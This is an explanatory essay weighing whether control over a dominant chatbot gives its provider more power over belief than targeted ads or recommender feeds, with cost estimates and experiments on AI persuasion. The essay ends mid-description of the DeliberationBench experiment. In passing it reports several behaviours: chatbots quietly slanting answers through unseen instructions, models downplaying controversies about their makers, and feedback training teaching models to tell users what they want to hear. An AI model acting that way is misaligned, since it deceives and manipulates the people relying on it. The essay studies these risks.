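# Control over a widely used chatbot as a means of persuasion, compared with targeted advertising and recommender systems

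## How an advertisement, a feed and a chatbot each reach a person

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. A chatbot's provider is the company that trains or operates it and decides how it behaves for all its users. The provider could therefore use the chatbot for persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them.

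People disagree about whether control over a widely used chatbot is a stronger means of persuasion than targeted advertising or recommender systems. Targeted advertising shows a paid message to people whom the advertiser has selected using data about them. A recommender system is software that ranks existing items, such as posts or videos, for each user, and it produces the feeds of Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok. Researchers have studied both for years, which makes them useful comparisons for chatbots. The three work quite differently, and this is easiest to see by applying them to the same example. Suppose a city is about to vote on building a rail line, and one resident has not decided how to vote.

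### Advertising

Campaigns for and against the rail line each write an advertisement. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on Facebook into ad creation and ad delivery. During ad creation, a campaign supplies the text, pictures and link, states an objective and a budget, and describes its audience. It can pick people by traits Facebook has inferred, such as likely engagement with liberal political content, or upload names, email addresses and phone numbers for Facebook to match against its accounts. Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose which advertisement they see. The pro-rail campaign might show commuters a traffic jam and parents a message about clean air.

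Before Facebook shows the resident an advertisement, it runs an auction among all the advertisers whose audience includes her. It combines each bid with an estimate of how likely she is to respond and a measure of the advertisement's quality, based partly on feedback such as how many people hide it. An advertisement that Facebook rates as relevant to her can therefore beat a higher bid. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, a later account, lists the same factors. According to Meta's *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (2023), the models used in these decisions learn from people's activity both on and off the company's services.

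The advertiser writes the message, but the platform strongly influences who sees it. Ali and colleagues tested this by spending more than $13,000 on political advertisements. With identical targeting and budgets, registered Democrats made up over 65% of the people who saw the Democratic campaigns' advertisements and under 40% of those who saw the Republican ones. Reaching the other side also cost more. Among conservative users, a thousand showings cost $15.39 for a Bernie Sanders advertisement and $10.98 for a Donald Trump one. The researchers then built advertisements that looked the same to users but led Facebook's software to pages with different political content. The skew remained, so users' reactions alone could not explain it. The experiment covers only one small set of advertisements from 2019. Still, the auction could favour a rail campaign's existing supporters over the doubters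 it wants to reach, and Facebook's reports to advertisers did not break down viewers by political leaning.

The resident receives a finished message, which she can click or hide. If she is worried about the cost and the advertisement is about clean air, nothing further happens.

### The feed

The resident's feed can fill with posts about the rail line written by neighbours, journalists and campaigners, and the platform decides their order. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the process. The software gathers posts from the resident's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models predict what she will do with each one, using signals such as how long she usually spends on a post and how often she has scrolled quickly past a particular friend's posts in the past week. The software then orders the posts by a relevance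 score. Meta then adds recommended posts and advertisements, so a friend's post supporting the line may appear directly above an advertisement opposing it.

In a 2023 explainer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms predict engagement, such as likes, comments and viewing time, because users immediately react or fail to react to every post. A platform's real aims, such as revenue or users who keep coming back, give no usable guidance on which post to show somebody right now. He says YouTube optimises for expected watch time, and Facebook for a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

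X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to show the arithmetic. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the scoring rule in the 2023 release, where each post's score is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + further terms

In an example with invented probabilities, a feed ranks two posts about the rail line. A long explanation of the budget has a 3% chance of drawing a reply from the resident, 1% of a repost and 4% of a like, which gives a score of 0.405 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.435. A slogan has a 1% chance of a reply, 6% of a repost and 30% of a like, so it scores 0.345 and ranks lower. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the explanation's score falls to 0.18 and the slogan's to 0.26. The resident now sees the slogan first,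 even if the engineer who changed the weight has no view on railways.

A platform can also shrink a post's audience without removing the post. In a simplified simulation from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post barely affected its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The person who posted it may never suspect anything, since reach varies widely anyway.

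Outsiders have trouble seeing these choices even when the code is public. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, by tracing it back from the user's screen. They found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not include. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and they became harder to inspect after X built its own language model, Grok, into them.

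### The chatbot

Now the resident asks a chatbot whether the city should build the line. The model composes an answer piece by piece, drawing each fragment of a word from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Schematically, it samples from

P(answer | system prompt, memory, retrieved pages, conversation so far)

and training determines what the function P is. Initial training on a large body of text gives the model its stock of facts and arguments about railways. Post-training is the later stage, in which the provider teaches it how to behave in conversation. Anthropic, in a post on political even-handedness, describes one form of this: it rewards the model for answers that fit a set of chosen character traits, some of which concern political balance.

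The system prompt is a set of instructions the provider gives the model before the user writes anything, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is a published example. In an update on election safeguards, Anthropic says its system prompts include instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation, with the stated aim of helping people reach their own conclusions. The published text is not the whole prompt. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Claude's description of additional blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and web search, which follow the published core. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison concludes that crucial portions remain unpublished.

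Memory lets a chatbot use a person's earlier conversations when it answers a new question. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the harmless example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and may hear about it again when asking what to have for lunch. If the resident once complained about a ninety-minute commute, the answer on rail might open with journey times. This is personalisation, or changing a message or answer according to what is known about the recipient. It doesn't require retraining the model. In an experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers added summaries of a participant's earlier sessions to the system prompt or, in another group, a summary of an intake questionnaire.

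Where web search is on, the software also fetches pages, perhaps the council's cost estimate, and adds them to the text the model works from. The conversation is part of that text too, so when the resident objects that passenger forecasts are always too rosy, the next answer can address her objection. The answers influence her in turn. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, observe that language models "prompt back". For instance, an answer that ends by offering to compare the line with new bus lanes has already chosen the alternatives for her.

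Narayanan notes that a search term limits fairly tightly what a search engine can show, while a feed leaves the platform almost free to choose. A chatbot falls between these because the user's question fixes the topic but leaves nearly everything else open, including the order of the arguments, the adjectives, and which risks get a paragraph or no mention. Slant is a lean towards one side in what an answer includes, stresses or leaves out, and a provider could introduce it at any of the layers above. Overt persuasion means that the chatbot openly argues for a position, while quiet steering means that slant is built into ordinary answers without the user being told.

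### The channels compared

| | Advertisement | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the message | The advertiser | Other users, publishers, campaigners | The model, afresh for each question |
| Who chooses the recipient | The advertiser sets an audience; the auction picks within it | The platform's ranking software | The person, by opening a conversation |
| Can it answer objections? | No | The post cannot; its author or other readers may | Yes, at once and repeatedly |
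| Knowledge about the person | Inferred interests, contact details, activity on and off the platform | Past clicks, comments, viewing time, connections | Whatever the person has typed, plus memory and connected apps |
| Rival voices beside it | Other posts and advertisements, including the opponent's | Hundreds of competing posts | None, unless the answer reports or links to them |
| Can outsiders see it? | Partly: Facebook's Ad Library shows political advertisements, but not how the auction chose each viewer | Public posts, yes; each person's ranking, no | Hardly: conversations are private and some instructions unpublished |
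| Who started the exchange | The advertiser | The person opens the app; the platform picks what appears | Usually the person |

No channel has the advantage in every row of the table. A campaign with money can advertise to the resident the night before the vote even if she has never thought about the rail line, whereas a chatbot that waits for questions can reach her only if she asks. When she does ask, however, she reads a single account written for her, with no opposing advertisement below it. The channels also overlap, since some chatbots now carry advertisements.

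### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Some cases are easy to classify. A chatbot manipulates the resident if it invents a damning safety report about the rail line, but persuades her if it lays out the passenger figures and openly recommends a yes vote.

But the chatbot might follow an instruction she cannot see and write four true paragraphs on shorter journeys and one true sentence on the cost. She can check every reason in the answer, but not how the reasons were selected. Two people applying the same definition can disagree about whether this is persuasion. One, who thinks true and checkable reasons are enough, will say that it is, and that any newspaper columnist does the same. The other will reply that she trusted the answer as she would trust an impartial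 adviser, and would have read it differently had she known about the instruction.

Ordinary users' judgments of a chatbot also depend on whether they know it is advertising to them. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use chatbots, some of which embedded product recommendations in their answers. Participants rated the unlabelled advertising answers as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising, but called the practice manipulative once the researchers disclosed it. Chaudhary and Penn use the word even more broadly, and their concerns include writing suggestions that a user mistakes for her own thoughts. A claim that chatbots manipulate people can therefore mean several different things.

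### How researchers measure an effect

If residents who asked a chatbot about the railway line like it more than residents who did not, that is weak evidence that the chatbot persuaded them, because people who ask about railways may have liked them already. The problem is worse for advertising, because the auction sends each advertisement to people whom the platform already expects to respond.

Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who receives the message and who goes into a control group, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The choice of control matters as much as the randomising. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to daily conversations about relationships with a chatbot that retained earlier sessions, one that had their questionnaire answers, or one that kept nothing between sessions. Several attitudes changed over the five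 days mainly because of repeated use, whichever chatbot people had. Without the chatbot that kept nothing as a control, the researchers could have mistaken those changes for effects of personalisation.

Many experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Say the control group's average agreement that the city should build the line is 50, and the average among people who talked to a pro-rail chatbot is 55. The effect is 5 points. To compare it with a study that used another scale, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the SD is 25 points:

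5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD

A shift of 0.3 on a seven-step scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD. Akbulut and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 0.30 SD, which would be 7.5 points on the rail scale. The conversion can mislead, because the same 5-point shift would count as 0.5 SD in a group whose answers had an SD of only 10.

Other studies report the share of people who hold a view, so a percentage point in their results differs from a point on the rating scale. If the ratings in the rail example follow a bell curve, moving the average from 50 to 55 raises the share of residents above the midpoint by about 8 percentage points, from 50% to 58%. If most residents sit close to 0 or 100 and each shifts a little, the average can rise by the same 5 points while hardly anyone changes sides.

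## The case that one chatbot provider would hold a new power over belief

The case below combines arguments from technologists, social scientists, a security expert, a media scholar and others, none of whom makes the whole case alone.

1. A conversation can answer each objection as a person raises it.
2. People confide in a chatbot and trust it.
3. They bring it their questions, so nobody has to buy their attention.
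4. One company writes the message, delivers it and can measure what it does.
5. The exchange is private, so critics cannot see it or reply to it.
6. If most people use the same chatbot, no rival message cancels the effect.

According to this argument, the company behind a dominant chatbot could shift a whole population's beliefs in a way that neither advertisers nor feed-ranking platforms can. The effect of each conversation could be small, as long as it reached many people, pushed them in the same direction each time and kept recurring.

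### Conversation, trust and attention

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023), of the company Unanimous AI, compares a persuasive chatbot with a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature of a house and adjusts the heating to bring it to a target. The chatbot's target would be a belief or a purchase. It would make a point, register the person's reaction, change tactics and try again. Rosenberg grants that people usually call this a conversation, and that human salespeople do it too. He thinks software would do it better, partly because it could record which arguments work on each person. He likens social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, add that software can draft many replies, send the most persuasive one, and continue for as long as the person will.

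Rosenberg's imagined agents also track pupils, facial expressions and tone of voice. Someone typing to a chatbot reveals none of these, so the chatbot gets less feedback from her than his agents would. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) deals mainly with smart glasses, but several of the imbalances it lists also apply to text. The software may have a great deal of information about the person, who knows nothing about it, and it can produce more facts than she could check during the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for that last concern. It found that persuasive impact rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

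The premise about trust draws on *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), which lists what people stand to gain and lose when a model adapts to them individually, and finds the two hard to separate. Users trust a model that seems to understand them, and may then tell it more and rely on it too heavily. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people regard chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading, and so resist them less when they contradict what people already believe. This lower resistance can also do good, since preliminary evidence suggests that hearing the other side from a chatbot can reduce people's hostility towards that side.

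The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how trust could spread from one subject to another. An assistant correctly answers questions about daily life, where its user can check the answers, so she also believes it where she can't check, lets it summarise the news, and ends up tied to that product. A resident whose chatbot has correctly explained her lease and fixed her printer might believe it about the rail line for that reason alone. The essay gives a 30% chance that such an assistant will be possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, but calls its own probabilities "very made-up numbers".

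According to the same essay, a shortage of personal attention limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but a campaign can't supply everyone with an opinionated friend. A chatbot could talk to everyone at once. It wouldn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people trusted it and came back before the effect wore off.

Hackenburg and colleagues list the difficulty of getting people's attention among the obstacles to AI persuasion. Messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than skill, and few people outside a paid experiment will spend 14 minutes debating a policy with a chatbot. The need for attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign with a new bot, but it favors a company whose chatbot people already open every day.

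Some writers expect such companies to gain still more of the public's attention. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) uses the term "epistemic centralization" for the move from search engines, which give people a list of sources to compare, to systems that give a single answer. Chaudhary and Penn argue that technology companies want to stand between users and the web, and quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicting that a language model will sit in front of "just about everything". But if the resident never asks about the rail line, the provider would have to reach her through related questions, such as whether to buy a second car.

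### What one company can do and others cannot see

A single chatbot provider does the work of both an advertiser and a platform. Burtell and Woodside worry that if machines come to hold most of society's persuasive power, what people believe may depend on "a very small group of humans" who run the systems. Kirk and colleagues point out that training already concentrates influence this way, since a few developers write the guidelines and most earlier projects relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people.

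A provider could get better at persuasion by measuring its results. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people hired at $20 an hour, each of whom could report their opinion afterwards. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could also compare two versions of an answer in live use. These measurements would be less informative than they appear because, as the essay acknowledges, what people profess straight after a conversation may not be what they believe or what they will act on later. The provider also can't see how users vote, although it can see what they type in later chats.

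Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, bases the argument on privacy. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), he notes that governments seldom police the claims in political advertisements. He says societies rely on the press and public outcry to expose falsehoods, which cannot happen if only one person sees the message. He overstates this a little, because users can publish their conversations and researchers can question the chatbot to test it. However, neither method would show what the chatbot told another user based on that user's stored history.

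### Whether rival messages cancel out

Suppose each rail campaign's advertisements move the average resident 2 points toward its side on a 0–100 scale of support. A resident who sees both campaigns' advertisements ends up where she started, however much the campaigns have spent. This argument that competing messages cancel out depends on the two sides having similar skill, similar budgets and the same audience.

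Now suppose 80% of residents use one chatbot, which leans towards the line and moves them 2 points, while the other 20% use a rival that leans against it just as strongly. Average support rises:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points

If the market splits evenly, the average doesn't move, but the two groups of users end up 4 points apart because each has heard only one side. Competition could therefore protect the result of the vote but not individual judgement, unless people consult more than one chatbot.

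Even if opposing campaigns used equally good chatbots, their efforts might not start cancelling out again. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that if both campaigns depend on the same few suppliers, those suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Power would then pass to the suppliers even if every customer had equal access. This is the clearest published statement of the argument from central control, but it appears in the discussion of their results, and their experiments did not test it.

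A formal model gives a further reason to doubt that rivalry solves the problem. In Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, a ruling group can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Getting its way is worth H, and shifting a share x of the public costs c(x), which rises ever more steeply. In the last period of the game, a group that starts with support p below one half will pay to reach one half if

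c(½ − p) ≤ H

Take the illustrative values H = 1 and c(x) = 100x². The group can afford to shift up to 10% of the public, so it wins if it starts with at least 40% support and gives up if it starts with less. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter of that, the group can afford to shift up to 20% and wins if it starts with at least 30%.

With no rival, the group never pushes opinion further from an even split, because a divided public is the cheapest to turn round if the group's wishes change. If a rival may take power next, the group has a reason to push support above 60% while it can, because at the original costs that would be too expensive for the rival to reverse. Competition may therefore make the group push harder instead of producing a draw. In the model, money buys opinion by assumption and rivals take turns, whereas real campaigns advertise at the same time. The model does not estimate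 how much an actual chatbot could persuade people.

The market does not yet have the single dominant provider that this argument assumes. Several companies run popular chatbots, and Kirk and colleagues already described a crowded field with cheap open models in 2024. They also suggested that personalisation might become the way for providers to stand out. That could make users slow to switch, since they would lose an assistant adapted to them.

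### Which premises need central control

Answering people's objections requires no market power. A campaign could rent a language model to text residents and reply to their doubts one by one. If that were the only true premise, AI would make persuasion cheaper for everyone, and Hackenburg and colleagues think small charities and grassroots groups might gain ground on richer opponents. Any popular assistant already has its users' trust and attention, even in a crowded market, while the campaign's bot would have to earn both. Any provider can also write, deliver and measure its own messages in private, but its market share limits how many people it can persuade. Of these advantages, only the absence of rival messages requires one provider to dominate the market.

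Each premise also predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Premise | What we should observe if it is true |
|---|---|
| Dialogue answers objections | A conversation shifts views more than the same arguments in a fixed text |
| People confide and trust | People believe a claim more readily from a chatbot than from an advertisement or post, and what they have confided makes its arguments work better |
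| People bring the questions | Many people, including undecided ones, ask chatbots about contested subjects unprompted |
| One company writes, delivers and measures | One change by the provider tilts answers for all its users, and its own data reveal the effect on them |
| The exchange is private | A slant can last for months before journalists, researchers or users detect it |
| No rival message cancels the effect | Most people rely on one chatbot and rarely check it elsewhere; the effect shrinks when they do |

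### Four routes to harm

The six premises do not include a reason for a provider to use this power, and the most direct one is that its owner wants to. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could exploit the methods that make AI models safe, names providers and governments as the two kinds of actor able to steer models at scale. An owner with political aims can change the training or the system prompt without anyone's permission, and the paper cites Elon Musk's publicly announced "fixes" to Grok as a case. It also distinguishes censorship, where the model withholds information, from manipulation. A user might notice a refusal but is less likely to notice a selective answer.

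A provider could shape users' beliefs for commercial reasons alone. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders ask whether a chatbot recommends a hotel chain because the hotel suits the user or because the chain pays for each mention. They also ask whether a party's money or the owner's bias shapes the chatbot's political answers. They expect the pressure to come from the business model, and point to Google, whose search results they think now serve the company more than its users. A company's interest in its reputation may have a similar effect, whether or not anyone intends it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some models play down controversies about their makers.

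A government can also gain this power without building its own model, by compelling or pressuring the companies that build them. Ball and Hackemann describe Chinese rules from August 2023 that require generated content to align with "socialist core values". Providers reportedly have to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test their models, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also see pressure in the United States, where the Trump administration has pushed companies to remove instructions about diversity and inclusion. If one provider dominated, such pressure would be easier to apply because officials would have only one company to deal with. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition among many models as a safeguard.

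Finally, a chatbot can be slanted without its provider intending it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, explains how averaging raters' preferences produces such slant. A few thousand people rate answers, training combines their ratings into one signal, and billions of users get the resulting model. If 60% of the raters like directness and 40% like caveats, the model learns to be direct with everybody. If raters mildly preferred trains, the model would likewise learn to favor trains. Slant can also come from the training text. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when questioned in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese state control had shaped the text available in that language.

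Unlike the other routes, unintended slant gives nobody control over belief, and some of it has no common direction. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that training on customer feedback teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear, which would harden opinions on both sides of the rail question. Unintended slant could still influence more people than a deliberate campaign, since nobody has to plan it and there is no instruction for a whistleblower to reveal. Gârbacea proposes replacing the averaged signal with models that learn each person's preferences, and thinks limits on personalisation can keep the risk of manipulation manageable. Such models would remove some of the uniform slant, but the provider would have to learn much more about each user.

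## Two cases that the danger is overstated

Some critics accept that a chatbot can win an argument but doubt that it can change the views of a whole population. Others think chatbots do change people's views, mostly for the better. It is hard to hold both positions fully, because a chatbot that changes very few people's views can't do much good through persuasion.

### Why persuasion may stay weak at scale

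Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, has made the first case in several places, at greatest length with Sacha Altay in *Don't panic yet*. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting hold of people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already have is harder still. Neither author writes the argument as an equation, but it fits one:

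lasting change in opinion = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts − effect of opposing messages

Experiments on chatbots mostly measure the effect per conversation. The researchers pay people to take part, which fixes the first two terms in advance. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that is ten times as persuasive per conversation has no greater total effect if only a tenth as many people talk to it.

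Simon and Altay also expect the effect per conversation to be small, at least in elections. Many voters acquire a party loyalty early in life and judge new information through it. They do adjust their beliefs when they learn something, but usually only a little and rarely for long.

The case that control over a chatbot gives a new power over belief relies on small, repeated influences, and psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. Simon and Altay doubt that this carries over to politics. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely, and in other experiments the effect disappeared when people did not trust the source. This objection is weaker for a chatbot that its users trust. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for news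 and information about politics, but the same people might well trust an answer they didn't see as political.

The last factor in the equation is opposing messages. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford points out that people persuaded by a chatbot will probably hear the other side as well, especially during an election campaign, and that whatever led them to their original belief is likely to influence them again. Hackenburg and colleagues add that nobody knows how often a conversation with a chatbot replaces some other persuasive message. If the rail resident would otherwise have spent those ten minutes on a campaigner's website, the chatbot's net effect is smaller than an experiment would suggest.

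In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon likens the current alarm to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a data firm whose claims about microtargeting critics dismissed as marketing hype. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will erode people's trust in them.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) add cost estimates to the argument in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They separate receiving a message from accepting it, a distinction they take from political science, and criticize earlier research on chatbots for studying almost only acceptance.

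They first measured acceptance. In an experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, and the effect had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

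The cost comparison starts from the 5 points that lasted:

cost per persuaded voter = price of one exposure ÷ chance that it persuades

Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that unskippable YouTube advertisements cost about $50 per thousand showings in the 2024 election, or five cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than study participants told to watch carefully, so the researchers counted only 1% of the advertisement's 5-point effect, or 0.05 points. Dividing five cents by 0.0005 gives $100 per person persuaded. For the chatbot, they counted the full 5 points and tried three ways of finding people to talk to it.

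| Method | Price of one exposure or conversation | Assumed effect, percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with Meta advertisements inviting people to talk | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with the same kind of invitation and a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

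Simon reports that the range in the published version is $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here means someone who newly supports the tuition policy after five weeks, and nobody observed any votes.

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of how the researchers discounted the two effects. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of an advertisement's survey effect would remain in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest because field trials of campaign messages often find very little effect. At the median, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect were also cut to 14%, its cost would rise to between roughly $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people they recruited through Meta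 were less willing to engage with it than the paid participants were.

Their figures on scale support the sceptics better than the prices do. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a reward, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 supporters, or 0.04% of the people reached. The researchers assumed a figure of 0.05% for YouTube. They also assumed that a conversation has a hundred times the effect of an advertisement, but so few people engaged with the chatbot that this advantage disappeared.

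### Texting voters in 2026

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried to start conversations with voters by text message. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign loads its speeches, press releases and website into the system, and a chatbot texts voters and answers those who reply. One vendor's software also scores each person's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, so that the campaign knows whom to contact again.

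Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. If each of Vector's conversations had the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the 3 million texts would have won over about 1,750 people. Vector may have texted some voters more than once, so the share of people who engaged may be higher than the share of texts that led to conversations.

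A partner at Vector said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though they may not be paying attention the whole time. Changing minds is also only part of the purpose of these conversations. Parsi, for example, telephoned the voters the software had rated as strongly opposed to him.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, wrote after the vote that the large effects found in experiments had not appeared in the real world. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. He reasons that Republicans should have done better than their polls if those advertisements had won many late converts, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He finds the same absence abroad, citing OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that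 used ChatGPT, which covered five operations, none of which reached real audiences to any extent. He thinks the experiments found larger effects because people in them have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trusted source.

The comparison with the polls is weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement. A poll also could not detect 1,750 converts spread over many districts, however persuasive each conversation had been. The midterms do show how few people accept an invitation to talk. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also gives a lot of weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact, trusting it more than the experiments. Linch places current systems somewhere between an average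 person and an average professional persuader.

### When the audience is already there

All these persuaders had to pay for an audience that the provider of a popular chatbot already has. In the first chatbot row above, $3.63 of the $3.68 went to advertisements and five cents to running the model. A provider whose users come without being recruited by advertisements would pay only the five cents, or $1 per persuaded voter at the same assumed effect. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them. Tadepalli's argument mostly doesn't cover this situation, because he limits it to messages that try to persuade directly and sets aside manipulation by whoever controls a platform.

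In one field experiment, researchers in Zurich secretly used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. According to Linch, the accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users. The forum attracts people who are unusually willing to reconsider, so the result can't be generalized to everyone who uses a chatbot. But it is evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade only paid study participants.

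Some voters already ask chatbots about elections. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit district board. Run for Something, an organisation that supports liberal candidates, found that chatbots often gave uncertain answers about what the office was, or said it wasn't real. The candidate then created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that chatbots would recognise the race. Its chief technology officer expects voters to ask "before they go into the voting booth". The example shows that campaigns take such questions seriously, but not how many voters ask them.

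That number matters a lot because the provider still depends on people raising the subject. Simon and Altay report that in a 2024 survey of six countries, 24% of people had used generative AI to get information and 5% had used it to get the latest news. In a 2025 survey, the figure for news was 7%. These figures are old for such a fast-growing product, and they would not count a resident who asks about her commute and reads something about the rail line in the answer.

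In a hypothetical city of 500,000 adults, a campaign texts every adult and 1.2% reply, which leads to 6,000 conversations. If these conversations raise lasting support by 5 percentage points, the campaign gains 300 supporters. If 400,000 of the adults use one chatbot and 5% of them ask it about the line, the provider has 20,000 conversations and, at the same effect, gains 1,000 supporters. But the 5-point effect comes from a chatbot that argued openly for several minutes. If a slanted ordinary answer has a fifth of that effect, the provider gains 200 supporters, fewer than the campaign.

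The provider also can't remove every opposing message. Even without a rival chatbot, residents would still have newspapers, neighbours and party loyalties. Simon and Altay expect people to turn away from chatbots they think are biased, much as conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia. This offers little protection against bias that people don't notice, and they may also abandon an accurate chatbot because they wrongly think it is biased.

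### Chatbots may leave people better informed

The second case rests on the same persuasive ability but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). Linch reports that after people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 about conspiracy theories, their belief fell by 20% and was still lower two months later. A fall of that size would take a rating of 80 out of 100 down to 64. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a patient and well-read person would have done as well, but Linch notes that earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had been far less successful.

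Simon and Altay also point out that the dialogues did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a covert CIA programme. In later work, Costello and colleagues concluded that chatbots persuade by supplying facts and answering a person's particular arguments. If so, a chatbot might generally be more persuasive when the evidence supports its claims.

Most political questions have no answer that a fact-checker could confirm. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore uses another standard of good influence, the deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then state their views again. The paper argues that if a chatbot moves people in the same directions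 as this process, there is at least an initial reason to think its influence is legitimate.

The experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters discussed a group of proposals, while the control group chatted about travel. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners and were given no instruction to persuade anyone.

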